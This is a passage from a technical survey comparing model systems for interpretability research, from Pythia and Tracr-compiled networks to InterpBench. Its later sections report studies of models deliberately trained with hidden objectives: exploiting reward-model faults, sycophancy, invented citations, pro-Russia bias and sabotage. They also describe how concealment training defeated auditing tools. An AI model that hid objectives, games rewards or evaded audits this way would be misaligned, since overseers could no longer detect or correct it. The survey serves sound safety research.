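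EleutherAI also provides three 160-million-parameter models that differ only in the order of the training data, and three that differ only in their initial weights. Suppose that a head that carries "Eiffel" to the end of the prompt is in layer 7 in all three models of the first group, but in different layers across the second. Its position would then probably depend on the initial weights. With three models in each group, this would only be a lead to follow up on the ten-seed set.

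Pythia-160M pairs well with GPT-2 small. Both have 12 layers of 12 heads and 768-dimensional activations, so a method developed on one needs little extra computation to run on the other. They differ in their training data and in how they represent position, among other things, so a method's failure on Pythia-160M could have several causes. Its users would still know that the method doesn't work on every small transformer of that shape.

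Researchers have to check which version of a Pythia model they are using, because EleutherAI retrained the original suite. The page for EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B* lists the retrained models as the current release, with the old ones still available, and reports no difference in benchmark performance between the two. But they are different networks, so there is no reason to expect a head identified by layer and number in the old version to have the same function in the new one. EleutherAI also renamed all the models in January 2023, so a name in an early paper may not match the present one.

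All the Pythia models are base models, and EleutherAI warns that they won't follow instructions as a chatbot does. They were also trained on far less text than the trillions of tokens now common. Open data can also become unavailable. In 2023, the site hosting Books3, a collection of pirated books included in the Pile, removed it after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Researchers planning a long project that depends on exact retraining should store the data at the start, if they may lawfully do so.

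### OLMo and Gemma

OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, has a more modern design, and the institute publishes its weights, training data, code and many checkpoints. The first models and OLMo 2 came out in 2024, and Olmo 3 followed in November 2025, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The releases include models at successive stages of further training, such as learning to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. A researcher who finds a circuit in the base model can therefore check whether it is still there after each stage. To do the same with GPT-2 or Pythia, the researcher would first have to do the further training.

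Researchers can also search the open data for the sources of an answer. The survey by Barez and colleagues discusses OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in the training data that match a model's output word for word. A match shows that the model could have learned the passage, but not that the passage caused the answer, since the model might have given the same answer without it. To test whether it did, researchers would have to retrain the model without the passage or estimate the passage's effect mathematically, and the survey covers methods of both kinds.

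Sweeping the heads in a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo takes about 400 times as much compute as on GPT-2 small, and there is no set of ten seeds at that size. Some OLMo models are also averages of several runs from the last part of pretraining. This is a common way to improve performance, but it makes it harder to trace how a particular mechanism developed.

Google releases the weights of its Gemma models in both base and instruction-following versions, but not the training data or intermediate checkpoints. It trained the smaller Gemma 2 models, from 2024, partly to imitate the predictions of a larger model, so an outsider would need that larger model as well as the data to repeat the training.

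Gemma is attractive because of Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind released in 2024. They cover every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and some layers of the 27-billion version. Most academic groups couldn't train this many autoencoders, but they can now choose an existing feature and intervene on it without training their own. When Gemma 3 came out in 2025, the old autoencoders didn't fit the new models, so DeepMind had to train another collection, Gemma Scope 2, which it released that December.

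Unlike shared weights, which are the object of study itself, a shared dictionary is one approximation among many. If it has no entry for some feature, or merges two features into one, everyone who relies on it will miss the same thing. An important result on Gemma is therefore worth checking with a second dictionary, or with a method that uses none.

### How the choice depends on the purpose

The table leaves out the availability of weights as a criterion because every class includes at least some models with downloadable weights. The ratings of cost and resemblance are rough judgements.

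| System | Cost | Resemblance to deployed language models | Data and checkpoints | Copies from different seeds | Existing tools | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Very low | Weak | Neither from OpenAI | One; five Stanford replicas | Many | None for the mechanism |
| Pythia | Very low to moderate | Weak to moderate | Both | Ten at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters | Many | None for the mechanism |
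| OLMo | Moderate to high | Good | Both | No comparable set | Search of the training data | None for the mechanism |
| Gemma with Gemma Scope | Moderate to high | Good | Neither | One | Ready-made dictionaries | None for the mechanism |
| Networks built around a known mechanism | Very low | Very weak | Usually easy to produce | Cheap to add | Few | The mechanism |
| Planted-behaviour models | That of the model they start from | Moderate, apart from the planted habit | Often only for the planting | Cheap to add for the planting | Those of the starting model | The behaviour, roughly |
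| Game models | Very low | Very weak | Usually easy to produce | Cheap to add | Few | The state of the game |
| Biological models | Low to high | Weak | Data often public, checkpoints rarely | Rare | Few | The world, through incomplete databases |

No row is best in every column, and adding up the columns would be a mistake because most projects need only two or three of them. Someone with a new method for finding circuits mainly needs to know whether it finds the right ones. A network with a known mechanism is a good place to start, because a method that fails there can be dropped within a day. GPT-2 small or Pythia-160M is a reasonable next step, because ordinary training makes their mechanisms messier, but they are still small enough for exhaustive interventions.

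Pythia is the obvious choice for testing whether a circuit is an accident of one training run, provided that a model of 410 million parameters or fewer can have the circuit. Repeating the head sweep on all ten seeds of Pythia-160M takes 1,440 runs per prompt, which is still less than a thousandth of the compute needed for one sweep of a 70-billion-parameter model. OLMo takes more compute but is better for studying how further training changes a mechanism, because Pythia lacks the later stages of training and extra seeds can't replace them.

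A group that wants to find the features behind refusals could use either OLMo or an instruction-following Gemma. Gemma already has trained dictionaries, so they might have a first result in a week, but they couldn't trace the features back to the training data. OLMo would allow that, but they would probably have to train dictionaries first. Gemma is enough if they only need to know whether changing a feature changes the refusals.

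Testing a method for auditing models requires a planted-behaviour model, in which the behaviour is hidden from the auditor but known to someone else. Preferably, the model is built from a network with good tools, so that a failure is more likely to come from the method than from the software. Game and biological models suit researchers who want to know whether a network has learned something true about its subject and who have an outside record to check it against.

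## Models whose mechanism is known by construction

Researchers can test whether a method recovers mechanisms by trying it on a system that people designed and fully understand. In an early example from neuroscience, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods for studying brains to the MOS 6502 microprocessor, with discouraging results.

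### A microprocessor as the test animal

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" used a simulation of the MOS 6502 chip in which researchers could record or disable any of its 3,510 transistors while it started up one of three video games. Engineers know that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that control the registers (small stores for numbers) and the arithmetic unit. A successful analysis would produce roughly that description.

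One method was to disable transistors one at a time and see whether each game still started. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped every game, but for some of the others it stopped only one game. Those transistors perform simple functions, such as adding digits, that are not specific to any game, but a naive researcher might conclude from this test that one of them was specific to Donkey Kong. The switching rates of some transistors also varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although those transistors had no direct role in setting it.

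Other methods recovered true facts about the chip. One was a statistical test of whether activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in one game it missed the accumulator's obvious influence on the registers, and in another it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors in six patterns and identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Together, these results still did not reveal the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions. Many of them looked much like published findings about brains, so without the chip's design the researchers might not have noticed that anything was missing.

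The failure was partly due to the games. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from disabling transistors if the chip had repeated a single operation. A chip also differs from a brain in many ways, though several of the differences should make the chip easier to study, since it is deterministic and has only one type of transistor. Interpretability researchers use similar methods when they ablate components or label a feature from the examples that activate it, but a method designed for transformers should be tested on a transformer.

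### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a readable program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks do. A select-aggregate operation chooses which positions to look at and averages the values there, as an attention head does.

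The main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third line averages the selected values, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

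Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program, with a node for each operation.
2. It works out which values each node can produce. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are both limited. Here, is_x can only be 0 or 1.
3. It translates each node into a ready-made block. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP block, which often works as a lookup table. A select-aggregate operation becomes an attention head.
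4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each block comes after the ones whose results it needs.
5. It reserves separate dimensions for each variable in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to.
6. It converts all this into ordinary weight matrices.

The compiled network has 14 numbers at each position, twelve for the input and one each for is_x and frac_prevs. One MLP block and one attention head perform all the computation. Two other blocks do nothing and are present only because the architecture alternates attention and MLP blocks and has to start with attention.

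Researchers therefore know what a correct analysis should find and can see how a method would go wrong. For example, a linear probe could read whether a token is "x" (is_x) from the network's input, because the input already has a dimension for each token. Someone who relied on the probe might never notice that the MLP block computes is_x.

Compiled networks are very unlike trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that most of the weights and activations in compiled networks are zero. These networks also lack superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. These differences make the test too easy. A method that listed every component with non-zero weights would find the circuit in the example perfectly but would be useless on GPT-2, where every component has some non-zero weights.

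Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They froze the compiled weights and trained only a projection, penalising differences from the original network in the final output and the intermediate layers. The compressed networks dropped features that the task didn't need and stored less important ones in superposition. This is useful for studying superposition in a computation with several steps, but the components that did nothing before compression still do nothing afterwards.

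Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) present a different compiler in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*. It compiles programs made of condition-action rules. Given a single example of a pattern, one of the compiled networks applies it to new symbols, even meaningless ones. The researchers know what every neuron and connection contributes, and they show that the rule language can in principle express any computation. However, the compiled networks use a modified form of attention, and nobody knows whether trained language models follow patterns in the same way. The work is more useful for generating hypotheses about trained models than for testing methods.

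### Training a network to follow a chosen circuit

Interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts from an intended program but lets gradient descent find the weights. The researcher first assigns each step of the program to certain components of the network. An interchange intervention is another name for activation patching, here from one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. Training applies matching swaps to the program and the network, and penalises any difference between their outputs:

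L₁ = Σ Loss( P(b; V ← s), N(b; C(V) ← s) )

P is the program, N is the network, b is the base input, s is the source input, V is a step of the program, and C(V) is the set of network components assigned to V. The arrow means "takes the value it would have on". The sum runs over pairs of inputs.

This loss never tests components with no assigned step. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network of three components, only one of which belongs to the intended circuit. The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose the network sums its components' outputs, A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x, and A is the component in the circuit. Let the base be 1 and the source 4.

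| Intervention | A | B | C | Network's output | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| Swap A | 14 | 1 | −1 | 14 | 14 |
| Swap B | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 | 5 |

The network answers correctly and passes every swap of A, so L₁ is zero. B and C also affect the output, but they seem irrelevant because their effects normally cancel out. A circuit-finding method that reported B would be right about the network but would score lower against an answer key that contained only A.

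Strict interchange intervention training adds a second loss, which penalises the network if swapping an unassigned component U changes the answer:

L₂ = Σ Loss( y, N(b; U ← s) )

Here y is the correct output for the base. In the example, swapping B gives 8, but y is 5, so training would push B towards having no effect. A third term, Σ Loss(y, N(b)), keeps the network accurate without interventions.

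The strict version can still miss a component that affects the answer if that component's output is the same for every input. Suppose A computes 3x − 5, C always outputs 7, and the model adds the two. Swapping C between inputs replaces 7 with 7, so C passes the test, but setting C to zero changes the answer for x = 1 from 5 to −2. Swapping one unassigned component at a time can also miss components that back each other up. For later models, Gupta and colleagues therefore included each unassigned component in a swap with probability one half, so that training often changed several at once.

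### InterpBench and its realism

InterpBench contains 86 networks trained in the strict way. Eighty-five follow Tracr programs, 26 written by GPT-4 and 59 taken from a collection called TracrBench. The remaining network follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers found in GPT-2 small, which completes a sentence with the right person's name. The main evaluation uses 16 of the Tracr-based networks, with tasks such as removing repeated tokens or detecting spam from keywords.

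The trained networks have up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two. A circuit-finding method therefore has extra heads to rule out. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 networks until they passed every swap in a validation set, both inside and outside the circuit. Training usually took one to eight hours per network on a single graphics card.

They then compared the strict networks with others trained without the second loss. In the networks trained without it, swapping components outside the circuit often changed the output, as in the 3x + 2 example. In the strict networks, no component outside the circuit changed more than 9 per cent of the answers, and most changed none. However, the answer key is flawed for the network that copies its input unchanged. At least one component labelled as part of that network's circuit has no measurable effect,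 so a method that correctly ignores it may lose marks.

To check how realistic the networks were, Gupta and colleagues compared them with "natural" ones trained on the same tasks without a prescribed circuit. For the fraction-of-"x" task, they measured how far each network's distribution of weights was from the natural network's, with 0 meaning identical. The compiled network scored 6.87 and the strict one 0.16. But similar weights evidently don't guarantee a similar mechanism, because the network trained without the second loss scored 0.12 and its circuit was wrong.

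In a check more relevant to testing methods, InterpBench ran a circuit-finding method on each network at several thresholds, ablated everything the method rejected, and recorded the accuracy. Across five tasks, the correlation between accuracy on strict and natural networks was 0.80, compared with 0.57 for compiled and natural networks. The natural networks were tiny and trained on one artificial task, so this comparison shows that InterpBench resembles ordinary training at that scale, but can't show that it resembles language models.

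### Scoring a circuit-finding method

The methods in the comparison choose among edges, which are connections from one component's output to another's input. Most of them can rank edges by how likely they are to belong to the circuit. A ROC curve plots the share of true edges accepted against the share of false edges accepted as one moves down the ranking. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. It also equals the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one.

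Suppose a network has 10 edges, of which 3 are true, and a method ranks the true ones 1st, 2nd and 5th. There are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of one true and one false edge. The true edges in 1st and 2nd place each outrank all 7 false edges, and the one in 5th place outranks 5 of them. The area is (7 + 7 + 5)/21 = 19/21, or 0.90.

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods:

- ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) works backwards from the output, intervening on one edge at a time and removing it if the output changes too little.
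- Node-level subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping many.
- Edge-level subnetwork probing does the same for edges.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once from gradients, as attribution patching does for components.
- EAP with integrated gradients averages the gradients at several points between two inputs, which makes the estimates less dependent on the slope at one point.

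ACDC did well, as its comparisons with the other four show:

| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Chance that a random ACDC score is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Node-level subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 74% |
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 0.028 | 54% |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 91% |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 56% |

Earlier tests, which mostly used circuits found by hand as answer keys, had shown no clear difference between ACDC and node-level subnetwork probing. InterpBench separated them, which supports using more tasks and more reliable answer keys. ACDC's advantage over edge-level subnetwork probing is much less certain, because five methods make ten possible comparisons, and a common correction for that would require a p-value below 0.005. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but failing to find a difference on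 16 tasks doesn't show that there is none.

The training method may also have affected the ranking. The networks' gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every swap. Subnetwork probing and plain EAP depend on gradients, so they may have done badly for a reason that wouldn't apply to an ordinary network. ACDC may have benefited because it relies on interventions, and the networks had been trained to follow their circuits under interventions. EAP with integrated gradients did well, so small gradients don't prevent every gradient-based method from working.

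This weakens Gupta and colleagues' claim that a method which fails on the benchmark's simple networks won't give faithful results on large language models. The claim is a fair presumption for most methods, but developers should test a gradient-based method on a small network with gradients of normal size before dropping it.

### What the known circuit leaves out

The networks follow their circuits less closely under other interventions. Replacing a component outside the circuit with its average activation had almost no effect, but setting it to zero sometimes changed the network's answers. The effect was largest in the network for a program that compares the fractions of opening and closing symbols, where half of the components outside the circuit each changed at least 75 per cent of the answers when zeroed. In all but one of the other 15 networks, zeroing a component outside the circuit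 changed at most about 11 per cent of the answers. In the spam detector, zeroing the circuit's own components had no effect, while zeroing one outside it changed 10 per cent of the answers.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable. Both explanations are plausible. A component that always outputs 7 helps produce the network's answer, even though it carries no information about the input. It belongs in the circuit if the circuit is supposed to describe everything the network needs, but not if it is supposed to describe only the parts that respond to the input.

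Ablating everything outside the circuit at once causes more problems. When averages replaced the other components, the true circuits for classification tasks gave correct answers 63 to 100 per cent of the time. On the fraction-of-"x" task, none of the true circuit's answers were within 0.05 of the correct value, and only 29 per cent were within 0.1. A researcher who judged circuits by faithfulness alone would have rejected the right one. Changing so many activations together can put a network in a state that never arises in normal use, and this can also happen in language models.

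Each InterpBench network also performs only one task. In a language model, a component may contribute to hundreds of tasks, and separating them is much of the difficulty. Success on InterpBench is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle components with several uses. Gupta and colleagues suggest training future networks to contain many circuits each.

### Training methods on known circuits

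Known circuits can also serve as training data. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network, which takes a graph as its input, to predict which edges belong to a circuit. It learns from many networks with known circuits and then makes predictions for new ones, whereas the five methods above start from scratch on each network.

This required more examples than InterpBench had. They applied the strict training to 30 more TracrBench programs, but 21 of the resulting networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour and another program took too long to compile. The remaining 8 joined 84 networks from InterpBench. They excluded 51 of these 92 networks. One released network was defective, 2 were too similar to networks reserved for testing, and 48 had the same circuits as 8 networks they kept.

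InterpBench's 86 networks are much less varied than that number suggests. Many of the later programs apply a single function, such as squaring or halving, to each number separately, and one MLP block can do any of these. Finding that block in dozens of networks mostly repeats the same test, so developers should count distinct circuits when they report how widely they have tested a method.

Tan and colleagues also reran the five earlier methods on 16 reserved networks, and the ranking depended on how they drew the ROC curve. When they used circuits at ten fixed sizes, EAP with integrated gradients had the highest median area, and the new method scored 0.946, slightly above ACDC. When they used every available threshold, ACDC scored highest at 0.979, then EAP with integrated gradients at 0.975 and plain EAP at 0.960. The new method's best version scored 0.945 under that procedure. Plain EAP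 had done poorly in the original comparison, so its rank evidently depends on the tasks and the scoring procedure.

A method can also score a large area and still choose a poor circuit. Suppose a network has 190 edges, of which 10 are true, and a method ranks 10 false edges first and the 10 true ones next. Each true edge outranks 170 of the 180 false ones, so the area is 0.94, but a circuit made of the top 10 edges would contain no true ones. The real cases are less extreme but have the same cause, since the true circuits contained a median of only 5.7 per cent of the edges. When Tan and colleagues limited each predicted circuit to the size of the true one, a median of 53 per cent of the edges their method chose were correct, compared with 71 per cent for ACDC.

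Edge-level subnetwork probing and the new method ranked true edges about equally well, but the circuits from subnetwork probing reproduced the networks' behaviour much better. A method that preserves behaviour better is therefore not necessarily better at finding the true edges, because a set of edges can be enough for the task without being the set the builder put there. On an ordinary language model, where the true edges are unknown, researchers could have measured only the behaviour.

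A learned method might also come to recognise the marks of strict training in these networks. Testing it on the 16 reserved networks can't detect this because they were made in the same way, and Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to such networks. They also describe work by Huang and colleagues (2026) that reverses the compiler's job by rewriting a trained transformer as a RASP program and using interventions to isolate a small part that is sufficient for the task. This approach has recovered readable programs from small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. If it worked on larger ones, researchers would have candidate mechanisms for networks that nobody had designed, though other programs might also be sufficient.

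### Known features for sparse autoencoders

Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their comparison because networks with one small task have too few features to show superposition. A simpler test uses no network at all. The researcher invents a set of feature directions g, usually more than there are dimensions, and generates artificial activations from them:

x = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₘgₘ

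Most of the strengths a are zero in any one example, and the researcher decides how often each feature occurs and which occur together. After training an autoencoder on these activations, the researcher can compare its dictionary with the true directions, commonly by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Such a test can expose a penalty that favours the wrong dictionary. Suppose one feature means "France" and another "Paris", their directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and every text about Paris is also about France. The true dictionary describes a Paris text with both features at strength 1, for a total activity of 2. A false dictionary keeps the "France" direction but replaces "Paris" with a direction halfway between the two. It can describe the same text with the new direction alone, at strength √2, about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct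 every text perfectly, so a penalty on total activity favours the false one.

Comparing directions would reveal the error in the false dictionary's second entry, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the true "Paris" direction. Its "France" entry matches the true "France" direction exactly but is inactive on every text about Paris, a failure researchers call feature absorption. To catch that error, the researcher also has to compare when each entry is active with when the true feature is. In a language model, someone who found a "France" entry with such gaps couldn't easily tell whether the network or the autoencoder caused them.

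These tests depend on what their designer assumes about features. The formula makes every feature a fixed direction whose contribution adds to the others, but some features in language models seem to be circular, as Gupta and colleagues mention, and don't fit this assumption. An autoencoder could pass every test built on the formula and still misrepresent circular features. Artificial activations also don't feed into later layers, so they can't be used to test whether a method finds the features on which a computation depends. That test requires a network with known variables in superposition, such as a compressed Tracr model.

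## Models trained to have a known behaviour

The maker of a model with a planted behaviour knows less about how it works than the maker of an InterpBench network does, because nobody has prescribed the circuit. But the model can be a full-sized chatbot, and the behaviour can be one that worries people, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country. Auditors who haven't been told what the behaviour is try to find it, and someone who knows checks their answers.

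### What the maker knows

Someone who trains a language model to say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome whenever a prompt contains "please" has the training examples, but doesn't know how the network produces the answer. Training may have changed the stored fact, or added a component in a late layer that overwrites "Paris".

Training can also have unintended effects. The model might write shorter answers or lose some knowledge of geography. It might carry a trace of "Rome" in its activations on every prompt, even one about cookery. An auditing tool that detects this trace would score well on this model but fail on one that acquired the same habit another way, without the trace. Much recent research on planted models examines whether tools succeed on them for reasons that would also hold in models with nothing planted in them.

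### A blind audit by four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried to train a model to have an objective, which is harder to verify than a habit. They invented 52 faults in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents describing all 52 faults, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them.

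The model exploited the other five faults much more often than before, which it should not have done if it had learned only 47 separate habits. It also exploited new faults described only in a news article in the prompt, and did so more than it followed the described preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. This is good evidence of an objective in Marks and colleagues' sense, which is behaviour consistent with pursuing a goal across many settings. It does not show whether or how the network represents the goal.

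Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to the fictional faults and name more than 90 per cent of them.

| Team | Access | Hours until the key discovery | Total researcher-hours | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 | Succeeded |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 | Succeeded |
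| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Succeeded |
| 4 | Could only query the model | Over 14, without success | Over 70 | Found under 15 per cent of the behaviours |

Team 1's single researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which autoencoder features became active. One feature led the researcher to the made-up documents, which were about one in 10,000 texts in the data. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary semantic search for the same sentence would have turned up the same documents.

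Team 3 could have examined the weights but only queried the model, as Team 4 did. The main difference between them was the training data, though Team 4 also came from outside Anthropic. The game is therefore better evidence for giving auditors the data than for examining the network's internals. The data may also have made the task too easy, because the documents described the secret explicitly. A real objective might instead emerge from thousands of texts that never mention it. One way Team 3 found the answer relied on a fictional name, Carlos Mendoza, that recurred in the generated texts.

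People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Comparing four teams of different sizes is also not enough to rank the tools they used.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat an audit any number of times. The paper introduces 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. These behaviours include deferring to users who are wrong, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Two of the four models learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, one model had stronger training against revealing the behaviour.

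The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model, uses any extra tool it has, and then offers ten guesses. Another language model counts the audit as a success if any guess matches the behaviour the model was trained to have. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 tool configurations.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. The best tools worked from outside the network, using a second language model to write many varied prompts, such as raw text for the audited model to continue. They raised success to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. The same prompting techniques without the second model made no difference, partly because the agent seldom used them well. It never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. Steering the model's activations towards honesty lowered success to 22.3 per cent,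 because the steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have and the agent followed those leads.

In AuditBench, a model's training affected success as much as the choice of tool did. Average success across tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Tools that use activations raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest type, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models with stronger concealment training. Testing only the 14 easiest models would therefore have supported these interpretability tools and missed the cases where they reduced success.

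The agent found a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. This is one of the encouraging cases, but the model was one of twelve that Sheshadri and colleagues had used while developing their tools, and three other tools found the behaviour 14 or 15 times.

The list of planted behaviours is also incomplete as a record of what an auditor could find. Llama already had quirks of its own, and an agent that reports one of those gets no credit. And because every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, success rates don't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and flagged neither of two benign ones.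 But with only two benign models, an auditor who wrongly flags half of all such models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

### The Model Organism Lottery

AuditBench varied the training method but didn't hold constant how strongly each model showed its behaviour. Suppose (the figures are invented) that one method produces a model that gives bad baking advice in 60 per cent of relevant answers, and another produces one that does so in 15 per cent. If a tool exposes the behaviour only in the first model, the second method may have left fewer traces, or the second model may have learned the behaviour less well.

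Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, removed most of this ambiguity by matching behaviour rates. They used seven methods to train each of three harmless behaviours into two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The behaviours were repeating eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. Six of the methods add the behaviour after ordinary training has finished, using example answers, documents, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh mixes it into one stage of ordinary training. These combinations give 42 models, and repeats with reordered or regenerated data bring the total to 61.

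For each model, they measured the share of answers that showed the behaviour on 435 prompts that should trigger it, and adjusted the training until the versions of a behaviour roughly agreed. The rates for OLMo were:

| Behaviour | Before planting | Across the planted versions |
|---|---|---|
| False facts about cakes | 3% | 23–31% |
| Preference for Italian food | 3% | 9–15% |
| Submarines in military discussions | 21% | 75–81% |

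Nearly all versions were within six percentage points of the one with blended training. A six-point difference is a close match for submarines but a loose one for Italian food, where the rate rose by about 6 points in one version and by more than 11 in another. With 435 prompts, some of that gap is sampling error. The models almost never showed the behaviours on unrelated prompts. Szablewski and colleagues also checked whether a language model could guess the behaviour from ordinary answers to unrelated prompts. It often came close for OLMo's document-trained submarine models, so they left those models and their Gemma counterparts out of the main results.

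They then tried four tools that read or change activations. The activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain words about another model's activations. The logit lens shows which words a network's middle activations would make most likely if they were the final ones, and the Jacobian lens is a refinement of it. Steering exaggerates the difference between the model with the planted behaviour and the original until the behaviour shows up in unrelated answers.

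Despite the matching, versions of the same behaviour usually differed widely in how easily a tool exposed them. A training method that made models easy to interpret for one behaviour often made them hard to interpret for another, and the order of the methods sometimes changed between OLMo and Gemma. Most consistently, the blended versions, which are closest to ordinary training, were the hardest or second hardest for the oracle and for steering in essentially every comparison. Regenerating the submarine data with a language model also made the models harder to interpret, even though the behaviour and its rate stayed the same.

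The largest differences came from 96 further models trained by distillation, in which a "student" model is trained on the answers of a "teacher" model. Each student started from the other base model, so it could pick up the behaviour only from the text of those answers. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 41.1 per cent of attempts on the originally trained models and in 16.3 per cent on students of trained teachers. The students' average was lower for every behaviour and both base models, by 5 to 55 percentage points. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the behaviour is easy to identify in the original models partly because they were trained on texts with an unnatural style, whereas the students were not.

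Mixing unrelated data into the training of planted models does not necessarily make a benchmark more demanding. Many researchers had hoped it would make the models more realistic, and Minder and colleagues had found that even a little unrelated data hid the behaviour better. In the *Lottery* experiments, where half of the mixed data was unrelated, mixing substantially lowered accuracy in two of eight comparisons with the oracle on OLMo, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four.

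Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. The behaviours are harmless, and models with a billion parameters are probably too small for deception or other sophisticated misbehaviour. The blended versions change only one stage of training. They tested every student with the oracle but only some with the other tools. About 36 per cent of one dataset used for mixing was duplicates, so the mixed models probably saw some texts repeatedly. Retraining with the data in a different order changed the results little, but they tested this only on the cake models. The tools did badly on most of those models, and low scores tend to be similar.

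The experiments clearly show that a score on one planted model does little to predict the score on another. They don't show which version is the most realistic. The blended models have the strongest case for being realistic, because their training resembles what developers do. Distilled models can be just as hard to interpret, but that doesn't make them realistic. Nobody has yet measured how easily the same tools expose a comparable behaviour that arose by accident.

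The tools also did best when they could compare the model with the planted behaviour to the original. An outside auditor of a commercial model usually doesn't have the original, so even the 41.1 per cent may overstate how well the tools would work in such an audit.

### Checking what else the training changed

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, ask whether side effects explain some of this variation. They propose three requirements for a planted model. It should show the behaviour, keep the general abilities of the model it started from, and produce natural outputs and activations. They measure these as follows:

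- **Behaviour.** The share of trigger prompts on which the model shows the behaviour, and the share on matching prompts without the trigger. If the Eiffel Tower model answers "Rome" to 90 per cent of prompts with "please" and 85 per cent without, it has barely learned the rule.
- **Abilities.** Scores on a test of general knowledge and a test of conversation.
- **Naturalness of reasoning.** How well another language model can tell the planted model's written reasoning from the original's. An accuracy of 50 per cent, the same as guessing, is ideal.
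- **Naturalness of activations.** The share of words decoded from the difference between the two models' activations, on ordinary web text, that are relevant to the planted behaviour. Ideally there are none.

They reviewed eleven earlier projects and found that all reported the behaviour rate but none fully reported conversational ability. Their table marks AuditBench as reporting only the behaviour rate, although AuditBench's current version also reports checks for unintended behaviours and worse instruction-following.

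Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 models from Pando, a released collection whose models hide a decision rule, such as when to buy a car. The models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", and some gave no reasons even when asked. Training had damaged these models' ability to explain anything, so an auditor who failed to get an explanation from one would learn little about auditing. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models more gently, the logit lens's performance tended to improve most on those whose abilities recovered most.

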